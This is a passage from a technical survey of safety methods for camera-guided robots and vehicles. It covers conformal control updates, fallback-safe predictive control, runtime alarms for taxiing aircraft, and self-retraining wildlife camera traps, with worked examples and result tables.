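where ε is the target for the average loss and η is the step size. If the loss is 1 whenever a prediction set leaves out the true answer and 0 otherwise, this is the same kind of update as in adaptive conformal inference.

In an invented example, λ is a car's maximum speed in metres per second. The loss is 1 for each second in which the car has to brake hard and 0 otherwise. With ε = 0.02, η = 2 and a current maximum of 15, a second with hard braking lowers the maximum to 13.04, and a second without it raises the maximum to 15.04. It therefore takes 49 seconds without hard braking to make up for one with it. If fog made the car brake hard often enough, its maximum speed would fall without the system having to identify the fog.

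The guarantee needs an assumption that Lekeufack and colleagues call eventual safety. There must be a setting λ_safe and a number of steps K such that, whenever λ stays at or below λ_safe for K steps, the average loss over those steps is at most ε. The K steps allow for a vehicle that cannot slow down instantly. For a starting value that is not too far below λ_safe, the average loss over the first t steps, for any t from K onwards, is then at most

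ε + [(λ(1) − λ_safe)/η + K]/t.

If 5 metres per second is safe for the car and K is 3, the bracket equals 10/2 + 3 = 8. The car then brakes hard in at most 10 of the first 100 seconds and at most 208 of the first 10,000. The proof resembles the earlier one. Losses above the target push λ down, but after K steps in the safe region λ cannot fall further.

A system that outputs prediction sets always has a safe setting, because it can include every possible answer in the set. Someone has to show that a vehicle has a safe setting too, since even stopping may not be safe on a motorway.

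### A robot in a crowd and a conveyor belt

Lekeufack and colleagues simulated a robot crossing a busy junction on a university campus, using real pedestrian movements from a video in the Stanford Drone Dataset. The robot repeatedly plans a short path towards its goal, with a penalty for getting near people's predicted positions. The controller adjusts the penalty's weight, λ, so in this test a larger λ means more caution. The target was an average distance of at least 2 metres from the nearest person.

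| Planner | Time to goal | Collision | Smallest distance | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.6 s | Yes | 0.16 m | 4.06 m |
| Adaptive conformal inference, three step sizes | 24.7 to 27.2 s | Yes, all three | 0.08 to 0.80 m | 4.58 to 5.20 m |
| Conformal controller, η = 50 | 20.0 s | Yes | 0.61 m | 3.30 m |
| Conformal controller, η = 100, 500 or 1,000 | 16.2 to 17.4 s | No | 1.12 to 1.27 m | 3.60 to 3.99 m |
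| Fixed high penalty | Never arrived | No | 2.27 m | 6.29 m |

The controller reached the goal about 30% sooner than the planner with adaptive prediction sets. That planner's sets sometimes grew until they left no path, so the robot stopped and pedestrians walked into it. The simulation probably exaggerates this problem because it replayed recorded pedestrians, who could not step aside.

The planner with no penalty kept an average distance of 4.06 metres, twice the target, and still collided with someone, so meeting the target doesn't prevent collisions. The large step sizes probably explain the three collision-free runs better, because they let the penalty rise quickly when someone came near. A loss that counted only approaches within, say, a metre would reflect the risk of collision more closely. The evidence is also thin, because the table comes from nine runs through one video with the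 same start and goal.

In the second simulation, a robot picks items off a conveyor belt, and the controller sets the belt's speed between 0 and 1. A faster belt brings more items, but the chance that a grasp fails rises in proportion to the speed, reaching 20% at full speed. At most 5% of grasps may fail, so the fastest speed that meets this limit is 0.25. At that speed the robot grasps about 4.75 items per step, compared with 8 at full speed.

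The controller had no access to these formulas. Over 1,000 runs of 2,000 steps each, it kept the average failure rate within the 5% limit and did as well as a benchmark that used the right speed from the start. Two standard learning algorithms exceeded the limit. One was designed to maximise successful grasps, and the other was designed to minimise failures but learned too slowly.

The formulas stayed the same throughout, so this simulation doesn't test a change in conditions. If dirt on the robot's camera doubled the failure rate, the right speed would drop to 0.125, and the update would move the speed towards that value without having to detect the dirt. A conveyor belt suits the method because the robot observes every failed grasp immediately and a few failures are acceptable.

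Lekeufack and colleagues' guarantee covers the controller's losses but not its usefulness. In a third simulation, of stock trading, the controller kept losses within its limit even when its forecasts were slightly worse than random, but other strategies earned more.

### Errors that nobody notices

When the detector misses a pedestrian, the system can't record the error at the time, but it can identify some misses later, when the pedestrian is closer and the detector draws a box. If the system records only half of its errors, the update keeps the recorded error rate at the target, and the true rate settles at about twice the target.

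The system may detect a smaller share of its errors in fog, because the later frames it uses to check its decisions are foggy too. It would then record fewer errors and become less cautious while its real error rate rose. Tesla's camera-based monitor has a similar weakness. Radar or a driver's interventions would give more independent feedback.

### Late feedback and the first minutes of fog

Feedback can also come late. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024) describes the standard form of conformal decision theory, in which the system observes the truth about each step one step later. But a car travelling at 15 metres per second that fails to detect a pedestrian 50 metres away, then detects the same person at 20 metres, gets its feedback after two seconds. If it makes ten decisions a second, it has made 20 more by then.

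Even with immediate feedback, a limit on the long-run average error rate allows a run of errors when fog first arrives. In the worst case, every answer is wrong until the prediction set includes everything. The table gives the length of that run for adaptive conformal inference with a 10% target error rate. A long clear spell can raise the setting well above 0.1 before the fog arrives.

| Step size γ | Errors in a row, starting from 0.1 | Errors in a row, starting from 0.5 |
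|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 23 | 112 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

At ten decisions a second, a two-second delay adds about 20 errors to each figure. A run of 112 errors lasts about 11 seconds, and a car moving at 15 metres per second travels 168 metres in that time. Real runs would usually be shorter, since the set widens after each error and may include the right answer sooner.

A large step size shortens the run of errors but makes the system erratic. With γ = 0.5, a single error moves the setting from 0.1 to −0.35, and the set then includes every answer for the next seven steps. A car acting on such sets might brake hard after every isolated error. Gibbs and Candès derive an error bound that is tightest when the step size is proportional to the square root of how much the ideal setting changes from one step to the next. Engineers don't know that change in advance, and the change is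 largest when a car enters a fog bank. Starting from a threshold calibrated for fog would avoid most of the run, but the car would again have to recognise the fog.

### What a stopped system can learn

Stopping removes the feedback that would show whether the stop was necessary. For example, a car that stops at the edge of a flooded road collects no data on whether it could have crossed.

The update rule counts this absence of error signals as success. Suppose repeated hard braking has lowered the maximum speed in the earlier example to zero. Each second at a standstill has a loss of 0, so the maximum rises by 0.04 metres per second. After 125 seconds the car is allowed to drive at 5 metres per second again, whether or not the fog has cleared.

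If the fog stays, the car speeds up until it has to brake hard, then slows down and speeds up again. In the long run it brakes hard in about one second out of 50, which is the target. That rate may be tolerable for hard braking but not for collisions, so the loss has to be an event that is acceptable at the target rate. Engineers could instead freeze the setting while the car stands still, but then the car would never start again without some other signal, such as a measurement of visibility.

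Lekeufack and colleagues also describe a version that uses conformal risk control to fix λ before deployment. For each calibration case, it requires the loss that every possible setting of λ would have produced, including losses from decisions the system did not take. The researchers suggest trying it where simulators or existing data can provide these losses. This version again assumes that calibration and deployment cases are exchangeable, so its guarantee would not cover a car in weather that the simulator had left out.

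### Which errors in a forecast matter

Feedback corrects a system only after its decisions have turned out badly. Researchers have recently studied how accurate a forecast must be before a system can safely act on it. Full calibration requires the average outcome to match the forecast at every forecast value. This is impractical when a forecast covers many possible outcomes, because the amount of data required grows exponentially with the number of outcomes.

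Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025) show in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* that a weaker condition called decision calibration can be enough. It requires forecasts to be right on average across all the cases that lead to the same action. Suppose a car brakes only when the forecast chance of an obstacle is above 5%, so it drives on at forecasts of 1% and 3%, which are equally common. If obstacles actually appear in 3% of the cases forecast at 1%, and in 1% of those forecast at 3%, both forecasts are wrong but their average of 2% is right. The car should still drive on in both cases, because both true rates are below 5%.

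If a forecast is decision calibrated, acting as if it were correct gives the best expected result in the worst case that the calibration guarantee allows. Under a weaker guarantee, the best worst-case policy may be to act on a more pessimistic forecast, which Kiyani and colleagues show how to compute. With no guarantee, the best worst-case policy is to ignore the forecast and choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. In their tests on two datasets, a pessimistic rule did better than trusting the forecast under distribution shifts that preserved the calibration guarantee, and only slightly worse without a shift. Fog may well break that guarantee, in which case the result would no longer apply.

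*Learning Decision-Focused Uncertainty Representations* (Yeh, 2026) argues that developers should learn, calibrate and judge uncertainty by the decisions it enables. One of the thesis's methods trains a model to suit the conformal calibration applied afterwards. For marking tumours in medical images, this method met the same limits on missed tumour pixels as calibrating only after training, with far fewer false positives. The approach might also help detectors that meet a limit on misses only by raising dozens of false alarms per image.

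### Preciado's certificate for predictive control

A predictive controller forecasts the near future and chooses the plan with the lowest expected cost. *Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control* (Preciado, 2026) shows that a forecast can be right on average and still mislead such a controller. In an example with invented numbers, a car approaches pedestrians at low speed half the time and at high speed the other half, and forecasts a 50% chance that each will step into the road.

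| | Low speed | High speed |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast chance of stepping out | 50% | 50% |
| Actual frequency | 40% | 60% |
| Cost if the pedestrian steps out | 1 | 5 |
| Expected cost according to the forecast | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Actual expected cost | 0.4 | 3.0 |

The forecast errors average zero, but the controller's predicted average cost is 1.5, while the true average is 1.7. The prediction is too low because the forecast is too low where mistakes add more to the cost. Preciado therefore weights each forecast error by its effect on the cost of the chosen plan and requires the weighted errors to average zero. In this example, they average (−0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 5)/2 = 0.2.

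The underestimate also changes if the car drives fast more often, rising to 0.35 if three quarters of the approaches are fast. To cover such changes, Preciado's procedure measures a second average, which adds the fast cases and subtracts the slow ones. In the example, it is (0.1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.3. If t describes the shift, with t = 0 for equal shares and t = 0.5 for three quarters fast, the underestimate is 0.2 + 0.3t.

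Real measurements have sampling error. If the measured averages are m₀ and m₁, with margins of error r₀ and r₁, the size of the controller's cost error is at most

|m₀ + t m₁| + r₀ + |t| r₁.

With margins of 0.03 each, the bound at t = 0.5 is 0.35 + 0.03 + 0.015 = 0.395. If that is below the error engineers can tolerate, they can certify the controller for this shift. The bounds computed from one set of validation data hold for every t in the chosen range at once with a stated probability, such as 95%, so engineers can choose t after seeing the results.

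The bound holds only under several conditions:

- The forecaster and the controller stay unchanged, and the expected cost of a plan depends linearly on the forecast.
- The shift changes how often each situation occurs, but not what tends to happen in it.
- Engineers know how often the situations occur in the validation data and specify the possible shifts independently of that data.
- The validation episodes are independent of one another, and the weighted errors have known limits.

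The second condition matters most for weather. The procedure can cover a foggier season if the controller can detect fog and the validation data contain enough of it. It cannot cover a new layer of dirt that makes pedestrians appear without warning more often in situations that look the same to the controller.

Preciado tested the procedure on a simulated vehicle that wind pushes in one of two ways, with 240 starting situations. The forecaster did not use the vehicle's position or speed. Its standard calibration error was only 0.005, yet the controller's estimate of its average cost was 0.123, or about 4%, too low. Preciado then corrected the forecaster in two ways and validated the original and both corrected versions on 100,000 new episodes, with a tolerance of 0.04. The shifts made fast starts more or less common.

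| Forecaster | True cost error across the shifts | Largest certified bound | Shifts certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.030 to 0.216 | 0.228 | None |
| Corrected with the controller's cost weights | 0.005 to 0.013 | 0.032 | All |
| Corrected with position, speed and the forecast signal | 0.007 to 0.014 | 0.034 | All |

Preciado chose the tolerance knowing the simulation's true probabilities, and describes the result as highly predictable. At a tolerance of 0.02, the procedure certified nothing, although both corrected forecasters had true errors below 0.015. Few developers could collect 100,000 independent episodes in fog, and smaller samples give much looser bounds. In another of the paper's simulations, with 2,000 episodes, the tightest certified bound on a true error of 0.028 was 0.133.

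In all 200 repetitions with new calibration data, the correction that ignored the controller's cost weights gave lower costs than the one that used them. The correction without the weights had an advantage, because its inputs closely matched the simulation's formula. The cost weights are therefore more useful for checking a controller than for improving its forecasts.

The certificate bounds the average error in the controller's estimate of its own costs. It does not limit danger, because a controller can estimate those costs accurately and still choose plans that are too risky. The vehicle crossed its position limit in 6.1% of episodes with the correction that needs fewer resources and in 5.4% with the other.

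## An aircraft that hands over to a backup when its camera misleads it

An aircraft that taxis by camera can leave the runway soon after rain begins to distort the image. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, simulated this in X-Plane 11, a photorealistic flight simulator. A neural network estimated the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline. Each of 20 runs started in clear weather, and rain began after 20 seconds. The estimates deteriorated immediately, and the aircraft ran off the runway in all 20 runs.

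The update rules in the previous section would act too late here because they respond to errors that have already happened. The aircraft needs a warning before a bad estimate causes harm, and a safe action ready to take when the warning comes.

### Two plans at every step

Model predictive control (MPC) steers a machine by using a model of how it moves to plan several steps ahead. The controller carries out only the first action, then takes new measurements and makes a new plan. A robust version looks for plans that work for every measurement error and gust of wind within stated limits, but a camera's errors in heavy rain can exceed any such limit.

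Fallback-safe MPC therefore makes two plans at each step. The nominal plan uses the camera to carry out the task. The fallback plan uses only measurements that don't depend on the camera, such as the aircraft's speed. It must end in a recovery set, which is a set of states where the machine can remain safe indefinitely without the camera. For the aircraft, this means standing still on the runway, and for a delivery drone it could mean having landed in a field.

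The method works as follows:

1. The controller finds a nominal plan and a fallback plan that begin with the same action.
2. It carries out that action.
3. A runtime monitor checks the next camera image.
4. If there is no alarm, the controller makes two new plans. If there is an alarm, it ignores the new image and continues the fallback plan from the step before.

When the alarm sounds, the controller already has an escape route, which it calculated from the last trusted image.

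Keeping that option available restricts normal driving. In the simulation, the aircraft must stay within 6 metres of the centreline, and an estimate counts as reliable if it is off by at most 1.3 metres and 7 degrees. Suppose the aircraft needs 10 metres to stop. If it appears to be rolling parallel to the centreline, it may be pointing 7 degrees to one side and could drift 1.2 metres while braking. The controller has to allow for 1.3 + 1.2 = 2.5 metres of error and drift, so it must keep the estimated position within 3.5 metres of the centreline.

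Doubling both error limits would leave only about 1 metre on each side. Tighter limits leave more room, but the alarm must then respond to smaller errors.

### A landing and a road crossing

Sinha and colleagues first tested the planning on a simulated drone with a perfect alarm. The drone's vision normally located it to within 5 centimetres but reported random positions after a failure. In one test, the vision failed after 1.5 seconds, while the drone was landing. An ordinary robust controller, which assumed the position estimates were still good, crashed the drone. The fallback-safe controller broke off the landing and climbed away.

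In the other test, the drone had to cross a strip of ground where it must not land, such as a busy road. The fallback-safe controller slowed down and kept a landing place on the near side within reach until it found a route to one on the far side, then crossed. A comparison controller looked for a fallback only after the vision had failed. By then no safe landing place was within reach, and the drone came down on the strip.

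### What the safety claim assumes

If the controller can find both plans at the start, and the alarm sounds no later than the first unreliable estimate, the machine stays within its limits for the whole run. The proof builds each new fallback plan from the old one. After one step, the rest of the old plan is still valid, and adding one step inside the recovery set restores its original length. A controller that has a fallback plan at one step therefore also has one at the next, as long as the estimates stay within their error limits.

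The claim depends on these assumptions:

- The model of the machine's motion is right, and wind and other disturbances stay within known limits.
- The measurements that the fallback uses remain accurate in all conditions.
- Engineers know a recovery set and a way to stay in it without the camera.
- The monitor produces an anomaly score at every step. The score can be a poor guide to errors, but a poor score causes more false alarms.
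- Engineers have independent calibration runs with known true positions, made in the same mix of conditions as the later runs.

Bad weather can break more than just the last of these assumptions. Snow lengthens braking distances as well as changing the image, so the limits on disturbances have to cover a slippery runway. The choice of recovery set also matters, because the simulation counts an aircraft as safe if it stays on the runway, but staying on a real runway may be unsafe if another aircraft is about to land.

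### Calibrating an alarm that checks every step

A detector threshold like those set for different weather applies to one image at a time, but this alarm checks dozens of images in each run. Neighbouring images are too similar to count as exchangeable. Sinha and colleagues solve this by taking only one moment from each calibration run, the first step at which the position estimate exceeds its error limit. These moments are exchangeable because the runs are independent. Later faults in a run don't matter, because the fallback has already taken over by then.

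Suppose engineers record the anomaly score at the first fault in each of 19 faulty runs. They set the alarm at the lowest of these scores, so it would have caught every one of those faults. By the rank argument from the first section, the alarm then misses a new exchangeable fault with probability at most 1/20, or 5%. With n faulty runs the limit is 1/(n + 1), so a 1% limit requires 99 runs, not counting any without a fault.

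This may cause more false alarms. In this invented example, one of the 19 faults has an unusually low score of 0.31, and the next lowest is 0.52. The last column assumes 50 independent checks per run.

| Alarm threshold | Old faults caught | Chance of missing a new fault | Normal steps that set off the alarm | Normal runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 19 of 19 | At most 5% | 1% | 39% |
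| 0.52 | 18 of 19 | At most 10% | 0.1% | 5% |

One unusual fault makes the alarm interrupt about two in five normal runs instead of one in twenty. Repeated checks do not increase the risk of a miss, because an early alarm also starts the fallback in time, but each check adds another chance of a false alarm. In practice, neighbouring steps have similar scores, so false alarms would bunch together and affect fewer runs.

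Better calibration cannot solve this problem if the score is uninformative. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) examines robots that judge safety from a compressed description of the camera image. If a safe and an unsafe state have the same description, the robot has to treat them alike, so refusing the unsafe one means refusing the safe one too.

### Taxiing through rain, snow and darkness

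For the full test, Sinha and colleagues trained the position network on 40,000 images from clear mornings. They used the same kind of images to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder reconstructs unfamiliar images badly, so they used its reconstruction error as the anomaly score.

Each run had a one-in-three chance of a visual disturbance, which began after 13 to 19 seconds and built up over 5 seconds. The disturbance could be darkness, motion blur, noise, rain, rain with blur, snow on the ground, or falling snow with snow on the ground, and its severity ranged from a slight change to almost no visibility. The researchers calibrated the alarm on 100 runs, in which the simulator's true positions triggered the fallback, and tested it on 900 more.

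The share of faults that the alarm missed stayed below the calculated limit at every setting. With limits as low as 5%, the alarm almost never stopped an aircraft whose position estimates had stayed reliable. With a 10% limit, no aircraft left the runway. The researchers found that over 80% of the stopped aircraft would have run off the runway without the fallback.

The remaining stops, up to a fifth of the total, were unnecessary. The false alarm rate can still be near zero because a stop counts as a false alarm only if no estimate was unreliable, and an estimate can exceed its limit without sending the aircraft off the runway.

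The calibration set was too small to guarantee a miss rate below roughly 1 in 34, or 3%, because only about 33 of the 100 runs would have had trouble. The method also can't return the aircraft to normal operation, so an aircraft that stops for a short shower stays stopped until someone restarts it.

### TaxiNet and the states that lead off the runway

To avoid needless stops, an alarm should predict whether the aircraft will leave the runway, not whether an estimate is wrong. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) built such an alarm for TaxiNet in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*. TaxiNet is a neural network from an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline (*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, 2025). In the 2024 paper's simulation, it steers a Cessna at 5 metres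 per second using a camera on the right wing.

Reachability analysis identifies the states that lead to a failure. A state consists of the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its position along the runway and its heading. The analysis gives each state a value, which is the aircraft's smallest distance to the runway's edge over the next 10 seconds. A negative value means that the aircraft will leave the runway.

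Suppose TaxiNet steers the aircraft through four states whose distances to the edge are 4, 2, 1 and −0.5 metres. All four have the value −0.5, because they all lead to the same exit. A state's value is the smaller of its own distance and the next state's value, so the computer can work backwards from the edge instead of following every path to its end.

Chakraborty and colleagues trained a network to approximate these values for three times of day and two kinds of cloud cover. The whole calculation took about 15 hours, whereas they estimate that simulating a million separate runs would have taken 70 days. Because the values are approximations, they don't prove that the remaining states are safe.

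A simple darkness alarm would work badly because, in these results, darkness caused some failures and prevented others. On one runway, TaxiNet treated a side marking as the centreline in the morning and steered the aircraft off. From the same starting state at night, the marking was too dark to see and the aircraft stayed on the runway. From another starting state, the aircraft stayed on the runway in the morning but left it at night because darkness hid the centreline. Cloud cover made little difference because TaxiNet smooths and shrinks the images before using them.

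### A detector trained on the failures

The analysis is too slow to run on a moving aircraft, so Chakraborty and colleagues used it to label training images for a failure detector. They counted an image as unsafe if TaxiNet would steer the aircraft off the runway from the state it was in when the camera took the image. They trained the detector on 240,000 images of three runways in the morning and at night, then tested it on evening images of those runways and two new ones.

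They also tried simpler ways of labelling failures. Labels based on large position errors marked some states as unsafe even though the controller later recovered, and missed states from which a small error grew until the aircraft left the runway. Disagreement among five versions of TaxiNet also failed as a signal, because in some states all five confidently made the same mistake. The researchers compared these methods by mapping the states each one flagged, but gave no error rates.

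They calibrated the detector to catch 99.5% of unsafe images, which lowered the alarm threshold from a 50% estimated chance of failure to 1.9%. The first two columns of results are averages over all five runways.

| Calibration | Unsafe images caught | Images judged correctly | Judged correctly, San Francisco, clear evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (50% threshold) | 98.0% | 94.3% | 84.8% |
| On images like the training set | 99.2% | 89.8% | 72.3% |
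| With added images from the test conditions | 99.5% | 87.3% | 67.0% |

In the last row, the detector caught 99.9% of the unsafe images from San Francisco, one of the new runways. Almost all its mistakes there were therefore false alarms, which occurred on about a third of the images.

The 99.5% target applies to single images, whereas Sinha and colleagues calculate their limit for whole runs. An aircraft heading for the edge usually produces many unsafe images in a row, so the detector has several chances to detect the danger. But a late detection may be useless. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) argues that a monitor should assess the state a robot will be in when the switch to recovery is complete. A monitor that assesses only the present state can trigger the switch too late for recovery.

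### Slowing down or using another position estimate

Chakraborty and colleagues tried two fallbacks. The first replaces TaxiNet's position estimate with one from another sensor, such as GPS, whenever the detector flags an image. This greatly reduced the number of unsafe states. They simulated the other sensor by adding random noise to the true position, so the test did not cover cases where that sensor fails badly.

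The other fallback lowers the aircraft's speed by 0.01 metres per second for each flagged image. TaxiNet continues to steer, and it can turn the aircraft more sharply at low speed. If the detector flagged every image, at 25 images per second, the aircraft would take 20 seconds and 50 metres to stop. That is very gentle braking for an emergency, although TaxiNet may steer the aircraft clear of the edge long before it stops. The fallback ends when the detector accepts an image, so this system can return to normal, but the rule does not prevent it from switching back and forth.

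The slowing fallback reduced the share of states that led off the runway from 25.75% to 14.83%, a 42% reduction. In some of the remaining states, the aircraft is so close to the edge that steering can't save it. The percentages describe possible states rather than real runs, so they don't give the chance that a normal run leaves the runway.

Running the detector slowed the system from 33 to 25 control cycles per second. At taxiing speed, the aircraft travels 20 centimetres between decisions instead of 15, which hardly matters. At a landing speed of 70 metres per second, the distance would rise from 2.1 to 2.8 metres.

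The detector also missed some failures. Many of its errors occurred where a slight difference in position decides whether the aircraft stays on the runway, and where safe and unsafe images look almost the same. One test runway had yellow lines that confused TaxiNet, and the detector predicted the resulting failures poorly because none of its training runways had such lines.

Engineers can also retrain TaxiNet on the failures that the analysis finds. Retraining reduced the share of unsafe states by 20% without a detector running during operation, but it made TaxiNet worse in some states it had handled before.

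### Weather absent from the calibration runs

The yellow lines raise the question of what a guarantee is worth in conditions that engineers did not include. Sinha and colleagues' formula gives a partial answer. With n faulty calibration runs and a chosen risk level δ, the chance of missing a fault is at most

δ + 1/(n + 1) + D.

The last term, D, is the total variation distance between the distribution of faults in calibration and the distribution in use. It is the largest amount by which any one event's probability differs between the two. If the distributions are the same, D is 0.

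Suppose an alarm has a 5% limit under its calibration conditions, and one in ten faults in use comes from a kind of fog that no calibration run included. D is then at most 0.1, so the limit rises to 15%. If all the faults come from that fog, D can be 1 and the formula gives no guarantee. The alarm might still work, because fog is unlike the images used to train the autoencoder. But a featureless grey image may be easy to reconstruct, which would give it a low anomaly score.

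The X-Plane experiment did not test this, because the calibration and test runs had the same mix of weather. The same limitation applies to *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), which calibrates the vision of a simulated taxiing robot on images from the simulator that produced its training images.

Sinha and colleagues intend engineers to make new calibration runs before using a system somewhere new, for example when an aircraft trained on American runways moves to Europe. A hundred runs are much easier to collect than a new training set, but they still have to include the rare weather, and someone has to know the aircraft's true position throughout. In the last row of the TaxiNet table, adding images from the test conditions raised the average detection rate to the 99.5% target but also increased false alarms.

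Several monitors can cover one another's gaps. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds and test them on runway detection during landing. The first checks whether conditions are within the operating domain, the second whether the image resembles the training data, and the third whether the model's internal activity or output looks abnormal. A check of the weather report could keep an aircraft parked in fog whatever its camera shows, but it would not detect yellow lines.

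Feedback can reveal some changes missing from the calibration data. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) use a world model to predict a robot's next state, then compare the prediction with what the cameras show. They feed the difference into adaptive conformal inference, the update rule from the previous section. When predictions get worse, the robot considers a wider range of possible states and acts as if it were in the most dangerous one.

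The test of the new method used a simulated car in a slippery zone, where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. An earlier method measured disagreement among several prediction networks, but they all predicted the old speed, so they hardly disagreed and the car hit the obstacle. With the new method, the prediction error rose as soon as the car entered the zone, and the car turned away in time. The guarantee covers how often the prediction error exceeds the range the robot considers, not how often the robot crashes.

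### Alarms calibrated without failures

Faulty runs can be expensive or dangerous to collect, so some newer systems set their alarms using only normal runs. This limits false alarms but gives no guarantee about misses. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes one such system, UNISafe, which raises the alarm and switches to a learned fallback when a robot's world model becomes too uncertain. The table shows results from 1,000 simulated attempts to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one.

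| Safeguard | Succeeded | Failed | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Avoids known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with a cruder uncertainty measure | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The cruder version had the fewest failures but completed fewer tasks than the robot with no safeguard. Its failure rate alone would make it look like the best choice. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) therefore recommends reporting both the collision rate and how often the fallback takes over. UNISafe assumes that nothing disturbs the camera's view while the robot works, so these results don't show how it would perform with glare or dirt.

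A robot arm can tolerate more false alarms if its fallback lets it continue the task. *RESETTLE* (2026) starts a recovery when the disagreement within an arm's control model is too high at two decisions in a row. Across seven kinds of change to the scene or the robot, this happened in 78% to 100% of failed attempts, but also in 9% to 43% of successful ones. Calculating a recovery took 84 milliseconds. A false alarm may then send the arm on a short detour, whereas one would make Sinha and colleagues' aircraft stop for good.

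*Back to the Familiar Future* (2026) also sets its thresholds from successful runs and lets any one of several signals start a recovery. More signals can catch more kinds of failure, but each adds another source of false alarms. The online test covered only the first recovery in each run, so it doesn't show what happens if the arm needs to recover again.

### When no safe fallback exists

Fallback-safe MPC cannot begin a task unless it finds an escape route at the first step. In the drone example, if the road were so wide that the drone could not always reach a landing place while crossing, it would have to stay on the side where it started. Engineers could then add a sensor that does not rely on the camera, use a drone that can glide or fly farther without camera input, or exclude wide roads from the operating domain. Otherwise, they would have to accept that a camera failure over the road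 may cause a crash.

A vehicle may also lack a route because its computer has not found one in time. *Safety-Oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes a separate controller that calculates a path to a safe halt in parallel with the main plan. If the main planner runs out of time, the vehicle can follow that path or reuse a checked part of its previous plan.

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* lists fallbacks, in order, for a robot with no acceptable action left. The robot first tries to stop safely, then to reverse to its last good state, then to search for a new plan with more options, and finally asks a person to take over. The design assumes that a safe stop is always available. Waymo's cars in floodwater and traffic show that a safe stop can be unavailable on a public road, and a remote operator may need minutes to take over.

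*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes another approach, a system called FORTRESS that prepares many possible destinations. During normal flight, a vision-language model looks for places where a drone could land, such as empty flat roofs. Each query takes about 6 seconds. Another model lists dangers to avoid, such as people or fire. When an alarm sounds, the drone plans a route to a stored landing place, and tries another if it finds no safe route.

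The system still does not recognise unsafe scenes reliably. On images from a walking robot in a room under construction, the best of three versions flagged 82% of the unsafe scenes and accepted 98% of the safe ones. The other two flagged only 59% and 51% of the unsafe scenes. In the drone tests, an external motion-capture system supplied the drone's position, so the drone did not have to locate itself with a failed camera.

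FORTRESS also plans its route after the alarm, and the planning took 1.3 seconds on average. A hovering drone can wait that long, but an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second would roll farther in that time than the 6 metres of runway that Sinha and colleagues allow on each side of the centreline.

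## Wildlife cameras that retrain themselves

The aircraft in the previous section could stop on the runway until someone restarted it, but a camera that counts animals in a nature reserve can't stop for the whole dry season, when the grass may stay brown for months. A change that lasts this long can justify altering the model itself, unlike image repair and the rules for adjusting caution, which leave the model unchanged.

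Retraining a model is worthwhile only if a change in its input reduces accuracy and lasts longer than it takes to notice the change, gather examples and train. Changes around camera traps, which take a picture when something moves in front of them, often meet both conditions. The cameras stand in one place for months while the light, weather and vegetation change. Many have no network connection, so weeks or months can pass before anyone sees the pictures.

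Rastikerdar and Guan (2024), in *In-Situ Fine-Tuning of Wildlife Models in IoT-Enabled Camera Traps for Efficient Adaptation*, tested a small classifier trained on photographs from 154 sites in the Serengeti. It correctly identified 78.8% of new photographs from those sites, but only 19.3% to 66.4% at three other sites. With early photographs from the three sites added to the training data, its accuracy still fell by 9 to 28 percentage points between the first and last thirds of each site's photographs.

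### How WildFiT decides to retrain

Photographs of animals at a new site are rare and have no labels, but the camera records the empty background all the time. Rastikerdar and Guan's system, WildFiT, therefore carries a store of animals cut out of older, labelled photographs. It pastes them onto recent backgrounds to make training pictures whose labels it already knows. The whole process runs on a small computer attached to the camera:

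1. WildFiT compares each new background with a stored one from about the same time of day and the nearest date. If a statistical test finds a difference at the 5% level, it stores the new background.
2. After every 100 predictions, it tests whether the mix of predicted species has changed since the last training round.
3. If either test detects a change, WildFiT estimates how accurate the model now is.
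4. If the estimate is below the level it recorded after the last round, WildFiT makes new training pictures and fine-tunes the model, which means training it further from its current state.

The third step estimates the model's accuracy after a change to determine whether the change matters. For a new background, WildFiT pastes in animals kept out of training and checks how many the model recognises. For a new species mix, it only reweights the per-species accuracies it has already measured. Suppose the model recognises 95% of zebras and 60% of hyenas. If zebras fall from 90% to 50% of the animals and hyenas make up the rest, the estimated accuracy drops from 91.5% to 77.5%.

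In the pasted pictures, each animal appears where it stood in its original photograph, zebras and other herd animals appear in groups, and nocturnal animals get night backgrounds. Together, these rules raised average accuracy to 86.9%, from 82.9% with random placement.

Fine-tuning can also make a model forget a species. If no leopard has passed the camera for a month and the training pictures match the recent mix of species, the model may no longer recognise the next leopard. WildFiT uses both older and recent backgrounds and adds 20 pictures of every species. A training set that would have had 150 zebra pictures and no leopard pictures would instead have 170 zebra pictures and 20 leopard pictures.

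### What retraining gained and what it used

Rastikerdar and Guan tested WildFiT on about 141,000 archived photographs from 47 sites in three collections. They compared it with fine-tuning on real animal photographs from each site, using either the model's own labels or correct ones.

| Method | Serengeti S1 | Serengeti S4 | Enonkishu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs, model's own labels | 55.4% | 58.3% | 39.3% |
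| Real photographs, correct labels | 66.0% | 71.3% | 53.1% |
| WildFiT, one training round at the start | 79.8% | 74.7% | 66.0% |
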